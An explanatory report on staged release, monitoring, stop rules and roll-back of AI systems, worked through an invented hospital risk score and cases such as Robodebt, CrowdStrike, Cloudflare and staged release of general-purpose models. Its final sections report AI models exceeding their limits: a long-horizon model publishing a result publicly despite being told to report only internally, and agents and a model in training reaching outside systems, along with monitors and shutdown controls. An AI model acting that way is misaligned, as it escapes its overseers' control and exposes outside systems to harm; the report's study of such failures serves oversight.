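Thresholds should reflect how much each figure varies in normal weeks. Suppose a region usually has ten patients a week who wait too long for an intensive-care bed. If these cases are independent, a threshold of 17 would give a false alarm in about one normal week in 37. If the true rate rises by half, to 15 a week, the count has an 81% chance of reaching that threshold within four weeks. Raising the threshold to 20 would reduce false alarms to one normal week in nearly 300, but would cut the chance of detecting the rise within four weeks to 41%.

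The group follows nine measures in each of four regions, or 36 figures. If each one produced false alarms as often as the first threshold does, someone would have to investigate about one a week. That is manageable if crossing a threshold leads only to an inquiry, such as a morning spent reading charts, but a rule for stopping the trial needs stronger evidence.

### What gets in the way of monitoring

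A team writing such a plan will find little agreed guidance to copy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) reports what practitioners find difficult. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a wider AI consortium. Two reviewers sorted the comments and excerpts by theme. The report is therefore a good guide to what people in the field worry about, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails or test any method, and it mostly concerns generative AI.

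Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The last column below applies them to the invented group.

| NIST category | What it asks | Question for the hospital group (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do the patients with the highest scores still deteriorate most often? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Does every hospital get its scores within a minute? |
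| Human factors | Do people understand the system and get good results from it? | Do nurses still act on the alerts? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Is anyone entering false readings to move a patient up the queue? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Has the group reported serious incidents on time? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do patients elsewhere in the region wait longer? |

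The nine measures in the group's plan leave out two of the categories, security and compliance. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, and Rao and colleagues suggest that the subject may be relatively unexplored. That matters here because many cascades pass through people's habits.

The obstacles common to all six categories are a lack of trusted methods, poor visibility into AI systems, rapid change, weak incentives and cost. Workshop participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. OpenAI's reliance on thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o case looks like an example.

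Large-scale impacts are hard to monitor because a harm may be spread so thinly that nobody notices it. Rao and colleagues cite a paper that raises the question of how an incident report could capture harm to thousands of people that may not be observable in any one of them. Suppose each of the invented group's 730,000 patients a year waits two minutes longer for a nurse. Together they wait about 24,000 extra hours, and some will come to harm, but nobody files an incident report about a two-minute delay. The group can detect such a change only by comparing averages, which is why the plan measures how long patients wait after pressing the call button. Even this comparison fails if the people affected are outside the organisation's records. The problem is greater for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because no single organisation can see how people use them and nobody can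 recall them.

Another obstacle is that the developer and the deployer, the organisation that uses the model, each have only part of the information. A developer may not know how its model is used unless deployers monitor that use and report back, while a deployer often can't inspect the model or its training data. Sharing this information can be difficult because logs may contain personal data that a deployer cannot legally share without consent, and a developer may want to protect trade secrets or avoid lawsuits. For the hospital group's sepsis model, a contract could require the outside supplier to announce every new version and the group to send back weekly counts of warnings and confirmed cases. These counts are easier to share than patient records because they contain much less personal information.

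Human review can also fall behind the roll-out. Rao and colleagues found concern that reviewers can't keep up as a system gains users, and that qualified people are expensive and hard to hire. The invented group would face this problem if doctors reviewed every case on which the two scores disagree. The shadow run found 160 such cases a day across 40 hospitals, or four per hospital. Two doctors reading 20 charts a day each could review every such case while ten hospitals use the new score, but only a quarter of them once all 40 do.

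The two doctors should then start with the most serious cases, the 12 deteriorations a day that only the old score would have caught. The group has to keep the old score running silently to find them. In their remaining time, the doctors can read a random 28 of the other 148 cases each day. After 30 days they will have read 840 of these. If they find no harm, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of harm at about 0.36%, or roughly one harmed patient every two days among the cases they didn't read. Participants also asked how human reviewers should work with a language model that judges outputs automatically. A sensible check is for people to read a random sample of the cases the language model has passed, since otherwise nobody will find the errors it misses.

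### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, to do some of this monitoring. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and Annex I covers products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

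Article 60 covers real-world tests that a provider runs before putting a system on the market or into service, so it could apply to the pilot of a new product. The provider may run the test alone or with the organisations that will use the system, and must follow a written plan. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60* explains that the provider must send the plan to the national authority, obtain its approval and register the test. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit answer. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only Annex III systems used to be eligible. The 2026 amendment added products in Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices. A new Article 60a lets each country allow similar tests of Section B products, which now include machinery.

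Once a system is on the market, Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which is the part of the Act closest to the problem of cascades. The provider must base this work on a monitoring plan included in the system's technical documentation.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to the certification company AI CERTs, the European Commission's draft guidance gives providers two days to report after learning of a widespread infringement or damage to critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious outcomes. Separate rules govern most reports about medical devices.

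| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Wider real-world testing | 2 August 2026 |
| Post-market monitoring and reports of serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| Classification and requirements for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Classification and requirements for Annex I systems | 2 August 2028 |

The first date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* and the second from its *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*. The monitoring and reporting duties therefore formally apply already, but they may have little practical effect before December 2027 because they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet. Systems already on the market when those rules take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended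 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Guidance is also incomplete. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan. It consulted on guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 but had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared in summer 2026.

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes indirectly. In principle, this could cover a patient who dies while waiting for a bed that went to somebody else because of a faulty score. But the period for reporting the death starts only when the provider learns of it and connects it with the score. The provider is unlikely to make that connection unless the hospital counts the patients who waited.

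## Deciding whether to expand, hold or withdraw

When a measure crosses a threshold in the monitoring plan, somebody starts an inquiry, but the hospital group still has to decide how to act on the findings. As with the shadow run, it should write down in advance which results lead to which decision.

Some software companies already require this. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. According to its *Code Orange* (2025), each team that runs a service on its network has to define what counts as success or failure, the roll-out plan and what to do if a release fails. If a step fails, software starts the roll-back automatically. A hospital can also automate the roll-back for technical faults such as late scores. But it takes judgement to tell whether the score is making patients wait longer for beds, so the hospital's rules have to name who will decide as well as set numerical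 limits.

### Conditions and people

Suppose 20 hospitals, in four of the invented group's eight regions, have used the new score for eight weeks, and the group must decide about the other 20 hospitals. It knows 30-day outcomes only for patients from the first 26 days, which at 1,000 a day is 26,000 patients on each score. It compares each hospital with its own previous year to remove stable differences between hospitals. The sequential test then has a margin of about 0.5 percentage points of mortality.

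| Decision (invented example) | Conditions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Expand to all 40 hospitals | All of these: the estimated change in deaths is zero or lower; the test rules out a rise of more than 0.3 points; shared services could cope with all 40 hospitals; staff have rehearsed a roll-back | A committee, in which the managers of intensive-care beds and transfers each have a veto |
| Hold at 20 hospitals | Any condition for expansion is unmet, and no condition for withdrawal is met | Nobody: this is the default, for up to eight weeks |
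| Withdraw, everywhere or from the part affected | Any of these: the test shows a rise in deaths; reviewers trace five serious harms to the score; in four weeks, 60 patients in one region wait over four hours for an intensive-care bed, where 40 is normal and the holdback regions show no similar rise | The medical director, within a day |

The limit of 60 is stricter than the threshold for an inquiry. If the waits are independent, chance alone would produce 60 or more in about one normal four-week period in 500.

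The limit on deaths allows a rise of up to 0.3 percentage points because the trial can't rule out a much smaller rise in a reasonable time. A rise of 0.3 points would mean six more deaths a day among the group's 2,000 patients, so the group also requires the estimated change in deaths to be zero or lower, and keeps the test running after it expands.

Holding is the default so that a missed meeting or a split vote doesn't expose more patients to the model. A hold needs an end date because delay can also lead to deaths, and the committee should write down what it expects to learn by then. The head of the project shouldn't chair the committee.

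Stopping should be easier than expanding. In the invented group, the senior doctor on duty can return her own hospital to the old score, and the engineer on call can do so for all 20 if scores are wrong or missing. Neither needs permission, but both must explain their decision the next day, and only the committee can restart the score. Some stops will be needless. If the score saves one life per 1,000 admissions, stopping it at all 20 hospitals for a day would lead to about one extra death, while leaving it running with a fault that kills ten patients per 1,000 would lead to about ten. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above about one in 11.

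### Three sets of results

The table shows three results that the group might have after eight weeks.

| Measure (invented example) | Clear result | Ambiguous result | Good average, failing dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in 30-day mortality, in percentage points | −0.3 (−0.8 to +0.2) | +0.1 (−0.4 to +0.6) | −0.4 (−0.9 to +0.1) |
| Serious harms traced to the score | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Long waits for an intensive-care bed in four weeks, in the worst region | 43 | 49 | 68 |
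| Alerts answered within 15 minutes | 94% | 88%, down from 95% | 94% |

The group expands if it gets the clear result, provided that shared services can cope. With all 40 hospitals on the new score, doctors would order 210 scans a day, more than the 200 that radiologists could previously read. Suppose the group has since hired more radiologists and can read 240. Demand would then take up 88% of capacity, which is busy but manageable.

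With the ambiguous result, the group holds. After another eight weeks it will know the outcomes of 82,000 patients on each score, and the margin will shrink to about 0.3 points. If the estimate is then zero, the score just meets the condition for expansion. The group will also learn whether nurses are still answering fewer alerts. It should have decided in advance what to do if the estimate is still +0.1. Withdrawing would be reasonable in that case, because after 16 weeks there would be no sign of a benefit to set against the disruption.

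People will argue most about the last column. The 68 long waits exceed the limit of 60, but a fall of 0.4 points in mortality would mean four fewer deaths a day at the 20 hospitals, which supporters of the score will say justifies the waits. That figure may overstate the lives saved if some of the displaced patients went by ambulance to holdback regions and died there.

The group can withdraw the new score from one use and keep it for another. It can return bed allocation in the affected region to the old score, leave the ward alerts on the new one, and see whether the waits shorten over the next four weeks. This partial withdrawal is possible only if the bed-allocation program can still run on either score. The group expands the roll-out only once the bed manager is satisfied.

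### A pilot that didn't stop the expansion

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme had stages but no effective decision between them. The Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax-office records, and demanded repayment if it thought it had paid them too much. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a minister proposed the scheme as a budget measure in 2015, and it began as a pilot and grew in later budgets.

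*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) is a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. It explains that the department needed a person's income for each fortnight, but the tax office had only a total for each job. Officers used to ask employers for payroll records and averaged the total only as a last resort. Under the new process, the person had to supply the fortnightly figures, and software filled any gaps by spreading the total evenly over the period of employment.

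Averaging can make someone appear to owe a debt when they don't. In an invented example, a casual worker has one employer all year but earns her A$26,000 in only 13 of the 26 fortnights. She claims benefits in the other 13 and correctly reports no income for them. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

| Stage of the Australian scheme | What happened | Scale |
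|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Staff tried the new approach in a two-part pilot | 2,600 people |
| From July 2015 | Staff did by hand what the software would later do | 100,000 cases |
| From July 2016 | The department released the online system to a limited group | About 1,000 cases |
| From September 2016 | The department released it fully | About 783,000 cases expected in 2016–17 |

The pilot's results gave the department a reason to check whether people were staying silent about wrong debts. Only 40% of people contacted the department after its first letter, and half of those accepted the tax-office figures. About 2% appealed, which was below the usual rate and may have looked reassuring. But seven of the eight appeals that officials had decided led to a change, because people had supplied new information. Eight cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and most of the errors were slight. The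 pilot's final report is dated 25 August 2015, eight weeks after the department started on the 100,000 cases.

Those 100,000 cases were also a poor test of the online system. Everyone who responded spoke to an officer, who could listen and enter the figures, and the cases were generally more likely to involve real debts. Glenn criticises the project's managers for not recognising that these differences mattered.

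The limited release was too short to reveal slow harms. One woman received her first letter on 14 October 2016, and the system calculated a debt of A$4,386.09. An officer reduced it to A$507.55 on 17 January 2017, 95 days after the letter. The department had allowed fewer than 95 days between the limited release in July and the full release in September. It had originally planned the full release for 1 July.

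Its monitoring was weak too. Until 20 January 2017, the first letter didn't include the telephone number of the staff who could help. The complaints the department counted amounted to less than 1% of the letters it sent, but it often didn't record requests to correct a debt as complaints.

Glenn recommended a full evaluation before any further expansion, and then expansion in small steps. He concentrated on whether the system was clear and usable, and did not question the policy behind it. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the department's information. He also counted the Digital Transformation Agency's help with a redesign as an improvement. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, the agency had received four days for that work instead of four weeks, and asked the department not to present its involvement as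 an endorsement.

In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the recommendations. That November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, according to a statement by a later government, which counts more than 500,000 victims (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

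Clearer letters and better screens could not make averaging accurate or lawful. Officers had used employers' payroll records to calculate debts for years, so the department could have tested the method's accuracy before the pilot by recalculating a few hundred of those debts from averages and counting the errors. Withdrawal doesn't always require statistical evidence. If a lawyer finds that a system has no legal basis, good results elsewhere can't justify continuing.

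### Updates that skipped the stages

An organisation can have careful stages and still release some changes without them. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released each new version to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike treated its files of patterns for recognising attacks as configuration, not code, and released them without these stages.

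On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, one of these files started crashing Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of pattern with 21 fields, for which the software supplied only 20 values. The patterns used in tests, and in the first releases in March and April, accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. A pattern in the July file required a particular value there, so the software tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

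CrowdStrike had relied on a stress test in March, a program that checked the files, and four earlier releases that worked. None of those releases had required a particular value in the last field, so their success was no evidence that doing so would work. A test that required a particular value in each field would have found the fault. A canary release would almost certainly have found it too, because the computers crashed so soon after receiving the file.

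CrowdStrike has since added such tests, corrected the number of values and made the software check the length of the list. It releases new pattern files first to a canary and then to successively larger groups, pausing at each step to collect data. Customers can choose when and where to install them. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code.

Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 involved a machine-learning model that scores how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to make a prediction. Software generated this file from a database every few minutes and sent it to the whole network. Engineers were changing access permissions in the database one part at a time, and on the parts they had changed, the query that built the file also returned duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed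 about 60 features, but the duplicates took it over the limit of 200, and the programs that direct web traffic crashed when they read it.

The database change was gradual, but each new file went to the whole network at once. A file was good or bad depending on which part of the database the query reached, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Errors began at 11:28 UTC, and engineers restored an old file at 14:30.

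The effects also cascaded. Cloudflare's login check stopped working, so many customers could not reach the controls for their own sites. An older version of the traffic software didn't crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots by score then turned away real visitors, while those who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

Cloudflare promised to release configuration in stages, as it already did with software. Before that work was finished, another unstaged change on 5 December made 28% of the applications behind its network fail for about 25 minutes. Engineers were rushing to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in other software. Speed helps against attackers, but the company now accepts that it rarely needs to change the whole network almost instantly. A canary lasting a few minutes would delay the protection very little and would catch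 a fault that crashes servers immediately.

Cloudflare's later post, *Code Orange*, reports that by May 2026 most internal configuration changes went out gradually, with health checks and automatic roll-back. If a service can't read a new file, it should keep using the last good one. If it has none, it should let traffic through without the bot check. By the company's own assessment, the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

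Any change that can alter a score, or what a dependent does with it, should go through the stages, even if nobody would call it a new model. The hospital group makes many such changes. For example, a technician might lower the alert value from 20 to 18 at all 40 hospitals in one evening, or convert a laboratory result to different units. For emergencies, the group can have a faster route with one named approver, but the change still runs at a single hospital for 15 minutes before it goes to the others.

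### What a roll-back leaves behind

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but that did not repair computers that had already crashed. Five days later, just over 97% of the usual number of Windows computers were back online, and it took until 29 July to reach about 99%, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). After Cloudflare restored the old file, customers who had been unable to log in all tried again, which overloaded the control panel from 14:40 to 15:30.

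The invented group could have a similar rush. Suppose patients stay for five days on average, so the 20 hospitals on the new score have about 5,000 patients at any time. In the shadow run, 3% of patients had an alert from the old score only, and 5% from the new score only. A roll-back would then produce 150 new alerts at once and remove the alerts of 250 other patients. Some of those 250 would be in danger, so doctors should review them before their alerts disappear. The group needs a program that lists both sets of patients by ward.

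**Decisions already taken** need the same kind of list, because restoring the old score won't bring back a patient who was sent home yesterday partly because of the new one. The group should be able to use its log of both scores and staff actions to find every discharge, transfer and bed decision from the past few days in which staff used the new score. A doctor should phone any of these patients whom the old score would have flagged.

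The training records will still contain outcomes that the new score influenced, including any harm from its faults, so the group should stop retraining any model on them during the trial. Afterwards, developers may do better to keep the exposed patients' records and account for treatment than to leave them out, as long as nearly every record shows which version of the score was used and what staff did. Leaving out all the exposed patients would be simple, and over eight weeks they number 56,000, about 8% of a year's admissions. But if the trial ran in winter, next year's model would then learn from too few patients with influenza.

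Staff will also have got used to the new score, and may have stopped checking some of the patients the old one misses. The wards need a short notice listing the patients the old score handles worse, and someone should watch how staff respond to the old score's alerts for several weeks after the roll-back. Before and during the trial, nurses can assess a few patients each week without any score to stay in practice.

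Rolling back a model can cause a new fault if a dependent has been retuned for the new version. Suppose the new score runs two points higher than the old one, so a ward raises its alert value from 20 to 22. After the roll-back, a patient with an old score of 21 would no longer trigger an alert, as she would have before the trial. No program fails and no error message appears. Each dependent should keep settings for both versions and choose between them by reading the version attached to the score. Where that isn't possible, engineers have to restore the score and its dependents' settings together, from one saved package.

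### Rehearsing a roll-back

A written plan may depend on a password that has expired or a system that is down. During both outages, Cloudflare found that its own security controls kept staff from the tools they needed. Cloudflare says it has since built backup access to 18 important services, and that more than 200 staff practised using it on 7 April 2026. CrowdStrike promised to test roll-backs of its pattern files.

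The invented group can rehearse before the first hospital starts, and again before each larger stage:

1. On a test copy, engineers restore the old score and its dependents' settings. They run 1,000 stored patients and check that every score and alert matches the original.
2. At one live hospital, on a weekday morning with extra senior staff present, the doctor on duty gives the order. The wards know the date, but the engineer on call does not.
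3. The engineer uses the emergency login, as if the usual one had failed.
4. An observer records when the ward screens, the alerts, the sepsis model and the bed-allocation program each return to the old score.
5. Ward staff receive the list of patients whose alerts have changed and review them. The observer counts how many they get through in an hour.
6. Staff at a neighbouring hospital check that transferred patients arrive with the correct version of the score.
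7. The engineers restore the new score, and the group repeats any step that failed.

Before the first live stage, the hospital has no new score to withdraw, so the group rehearses the live steps on paper. In later rehearsals, how long each step takes matters as much as whether it works. If the ward screens change in five minutes but the bed-allocation program takes six hours, patients will compete for beds on two different scores in the meantime. The group should also include those six hours in the lag it used to set the size of its stages. The old score has to keep running throughout the roll-out, so its contract must outlast the final stage by at least the longest lag for which the group would want to withdraw.

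### When an update needs a new trial

A model that passes its trial will soon have a new version, and repeating the whole trial each time would take months. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) examines how much an earlier randomised trial can show about a version it did not include. Its method produces bounds, which are the best and worst average outcomes compatible with the trial's data and the method's assumptions.

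Two problems prevent an exact answer. First, a model normally gives the same output for the same inputs, so there may be types of patient for whom no version in the trial ever raised an alert. If the update flags these patients, the trial provides no evidence about what will happen. Second, staff may respond differently to the same alert if they think the updated model is more or less accurate.

Chen and Oberst summarise a model's performance in one number, such as its accuracy, and assume that, for a given output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome. They also assume that patients do equally well after a neutral output, such as no alert, whichever model produced it. Where the update and a trialled model both raise an alert, the outcomes of the trialled model's patients are therefore the worst to expect from the update if the trialled model performed worse, and the best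 to expect if it performed better. Where no trialled model gave the same output as the update, anything from no deaths to the death of every such patient remains possible.

Suppose the invented group has trialled the new score and now has an update slightly more accurate than any score in the trial. Engineers run the update on the patient records stored from the trial and compare its alerts with the ones staff saw.

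| Patients per 1,000 (invented example) | Deaths with the trialled score | Fewest deaths possible with the update | Most deaths possible with the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 without an alert from either | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 80 with an alert from both | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 20 with an alert only from the update | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 18 | 54 |

The update could lead to between 18 and 54 deaths per 1,000 patients, compared with 40 now, so the trial can't show whether the update is better. Chen and Oberst acknowledge that their bounds are pessimistic and suggest that a team might assume extra alerts do no harm. At most six of the 20 patients in the third row would then die, and the total could not exceed 40. As long as that assumption holds, the update should be no worse, and the group could adopt it.

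This result may not hold when effects cascade, because the underlying equations assume that a patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own characteristics, the output for that patient and the model's overall performance. They don't account for a bed going to another patient. Nor do they account for nurses' time, though twenty extra alerts per 1,000 patients means 40 more a day across the group, and each takes a nurse away from somebody else. The assumption about neutral outputs is also doubtful in a hospital, since staff who trust a score may assume that a patient is safe when it triggers no alert.

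A trial that includes at least two models can test some of this. The group can compare patients whom neither the old nor the new score would flag. If their death rate is higher at hospitals using the new score, by more than the test's margin for chance, the absence of an alert isn't neutral. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including several models that flag different patients. This also improves coverage, because a later update is more likely to match one of them for each type of patient.

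Chen and Oberst warn against choosing an update by accuracy alone, and illustrate this with a simulation. In it, the patients most likely to fall ill gain little from an alert, perhaps because doctors are already watching them. The paper's figures imply that one update is correct for 62.5% of patients and another for 47.5%. Yet 71% of patients survive with the less accurate update and 48% with the more accurate one, because the less accurate update flags the patients whom an alert helps most. Chen and Oberst chose the numbers to produce this result, so the simulation shows only that it is possible.

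The group can use coverage and shared capacity to decide how much evidence each update needs.

| Update (invented example) | Evidence the group needs |
|---|---|
| Faster code that gives identical scores | A replay of stored patients, then a brief canary |
| More accurate, with no alerts for types of patient that the trial didn't cover and no more alerts in total | The bounds from the earlier trial, a shadow run and short stages |
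| Alerts for types of patient that neither score flagged in the trial | A new trial that includes those patients |
| Noticeably more alerts, or a new dependent | New stages that measure beds, transfers and nurses' time |
| Less accurate overall, but cheaper | A new trial, because the earlier one sets no useful limit on the harm |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some updates to medical devices in advance. A company that applies to sell a device can include a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new application each time. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including the combined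 effect of the changes. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

Such a plan permits the supplier to update the device, but it doesn't show that a particular hospital can cope with the update. A supplier might follow its protocol, improve accuracy on its own test records and still send the invented group 40 more alerts a day. The group's contract should therefore require the supplier to provide each update several weeks before it goes live, so that the group can do a shadow run, and to keep the previous version available until the group has finished its own staged roll-out.

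## Staged release of general-purpose AI models

The hospital group can ask for several weeks' notice because its supplier has a limited number of customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell general-purpose models, which write letters, answer questions and program computers. They sell them to millions of people and businesses and can't agree a timetable with each one. They also release these models in stages, but in a different way.

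The developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything that depends on it. The developer knows who holds each account and how many requests arrive, but a student and a firm whose product serves a thousand clinics might send much the same requests, and the developer can't see further down the supply chain. So it can't rank dependents by severity and lag, or ask each owner to accept a change. It can only set rules for whole categories of users or uses.

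Many dependents also switch to a new version at once. In an invented example, 10,000 businesses each use a different model, and every update has a 1% chance of a fault that stops the business's work. If they all update in the same week, about 100 will have to stop, and the rest can take over some of their customers. If they all share one model, there is a 99% chance that none stop and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. The average number of businesses that stop is the same in both cases, but when a shared model fails, no business is left to take over the others' work.

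An ordinary canary release that sends a random 5% of requests to the new version can affect far more than 5% of tasks, because business software often sends a model a chain of requests for a single task. A task with 12 requests has a 46% chance of reaching the new version at least once (1 − 0.95¹²). To keep exposure near 5%, the developer has to assign whole accounts to one version or the other.

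Nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. In the formula k + rL from the section on stage sizes, L has no upper limit for such a model, because the harm continues for as long as anyone runs a faulty copy. A developer that wants to learn from reversible stages therefore has to do so before it publishes the weights.

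### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried an unusual solution to this problem with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text. It released weaker versions to everyone first, whereas a normal pilot gives the full model to a few people. In February 2019 it described the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce false or abusive text. It published two intermediate versions in May and August and the full model in November.

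In November OpenAI reported that people surveyed by Cornell University researchers had rated texts from the largest version of GPT-2 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. The August version was therefore a good guide to how convincing the largest version would be. Other researchers had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's texts, which the company thought too low for a detector to be used alone. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

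That last finding is weak because nobody can see how people use a model on their own computers. The delay also depended on other developers. In August 2019, two computer-science graduates published a copy about the same size as the version OpenAI was still holding back. The nine-month delay gave researchers time to build detectors and study the smaller versions, but OpenAI could not have extended it much further on its own.

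### Four steps and what each can show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now keep their strongest models on their own servers, where they can change who has access from one day to the next. They release these models in four steps, though they sometimes skip one or merge two.

| Step | Who uses the model | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Failures in long, real tasks, with full records of what the model did | Attackers, beginners and unfamiliar computer systems |
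| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has vetted | Faults that appear in other organisations' systems | Attackers, and any work the partners don't do |
| Restricted functions | The public, with some abilities blocked or kept for approved users | Faults in everyday use, and how often safeguards stop legitimate work | Harm from the blocked abilities |
| General access | Anyone, or anyone who pays | Rare failures, misuse and effects on people who never used the model | Slow effects, unless some users stay on the old version for comparison |

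The early stages of a release are small compared with the last one. Suppose a developer's staff give a model 400,000 tasks in a month without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 400,000. If the public then gives the model 100 million tasks a day, up to 750 a day could fail seriously, assuming the public uses the model as the staff did.

### Internal use and its outside effects

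Internal use can still reveal problems that testing misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work alone for very long periods. When a limited number of staff used it under monitoring, it behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not captured. Those tests suited models that work for a short time and then return to the user. A longer task gives a model more chances to go wrong, and steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

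OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering their instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user reviews it. To test these changes, engineers replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and over the next several weeks saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

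This is good evidence that a small stage can catch what tests miss. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because most of it comes from failures OpenAI already knew about. The company also gives no figures for how many people used the model, how often it misbehaved or how long the pause lasted.

Even an internal stage can have effects outside the company. During one internal evaluation, the same model published a result on a public website, although it had been told to report only inside OpenAI. The result was a better way to train a small language model, and the website hosted an open contest on that task. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. One of the six came from Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which a third firm was testing. This cascade was harmless and perhaps even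 useful, but OpenAI could not reverse it.

Other effects were harmful. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that agents under test at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems in 2026. Such a test can expose outside systems to risk before any customer has the model. An organisation that gives an agent tools should therefore treat even its first evaluation as a live stage, with a stop rule and somebody on duty.

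How quickly that person can act matters a great deal. On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI reached a public chatbot, though the company had meant it to work offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "control room" that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to read the alert and decide to give the order.

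The same article summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an 18 November post that sets out different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating the model. Once staff start using it, the model may have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code, so isolation protects less and OpenAI depends more on the model's behaviour and on live monitoring. Moving from research to internal use therefore greatly increases exposure, even though customers do not notice the change.

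### Selected partners

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered unusually good at finding software weaknesses, only to selected organisations. It wanted the people who maintain important software to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools.

Google used this step in the autumn with Gemini 4 Argon. It first gave access to governments and partners working on cybersecurity, through its Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* explains that Google vets each organisation, restricts the model to approved teams and forbids reselling or sharing access. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported on 30 September that access would widen once Google was convinced the model was robust enough. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for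 developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that free users still had to wait.

A developer can use a restricted stage to give defenders a head start, in which case it should choose defenders as partners. If it wants to learn how the model will behave in general use, it needs partners who resemble general users. Google sells Argon for legal and financial work as well as programming, and a few security teams can't show much about how it handles a contract or a set of accounts. The 13 days were also too short to reveal harms that take longer to appear, such as an error that an accountant finds at the end of the quarter.

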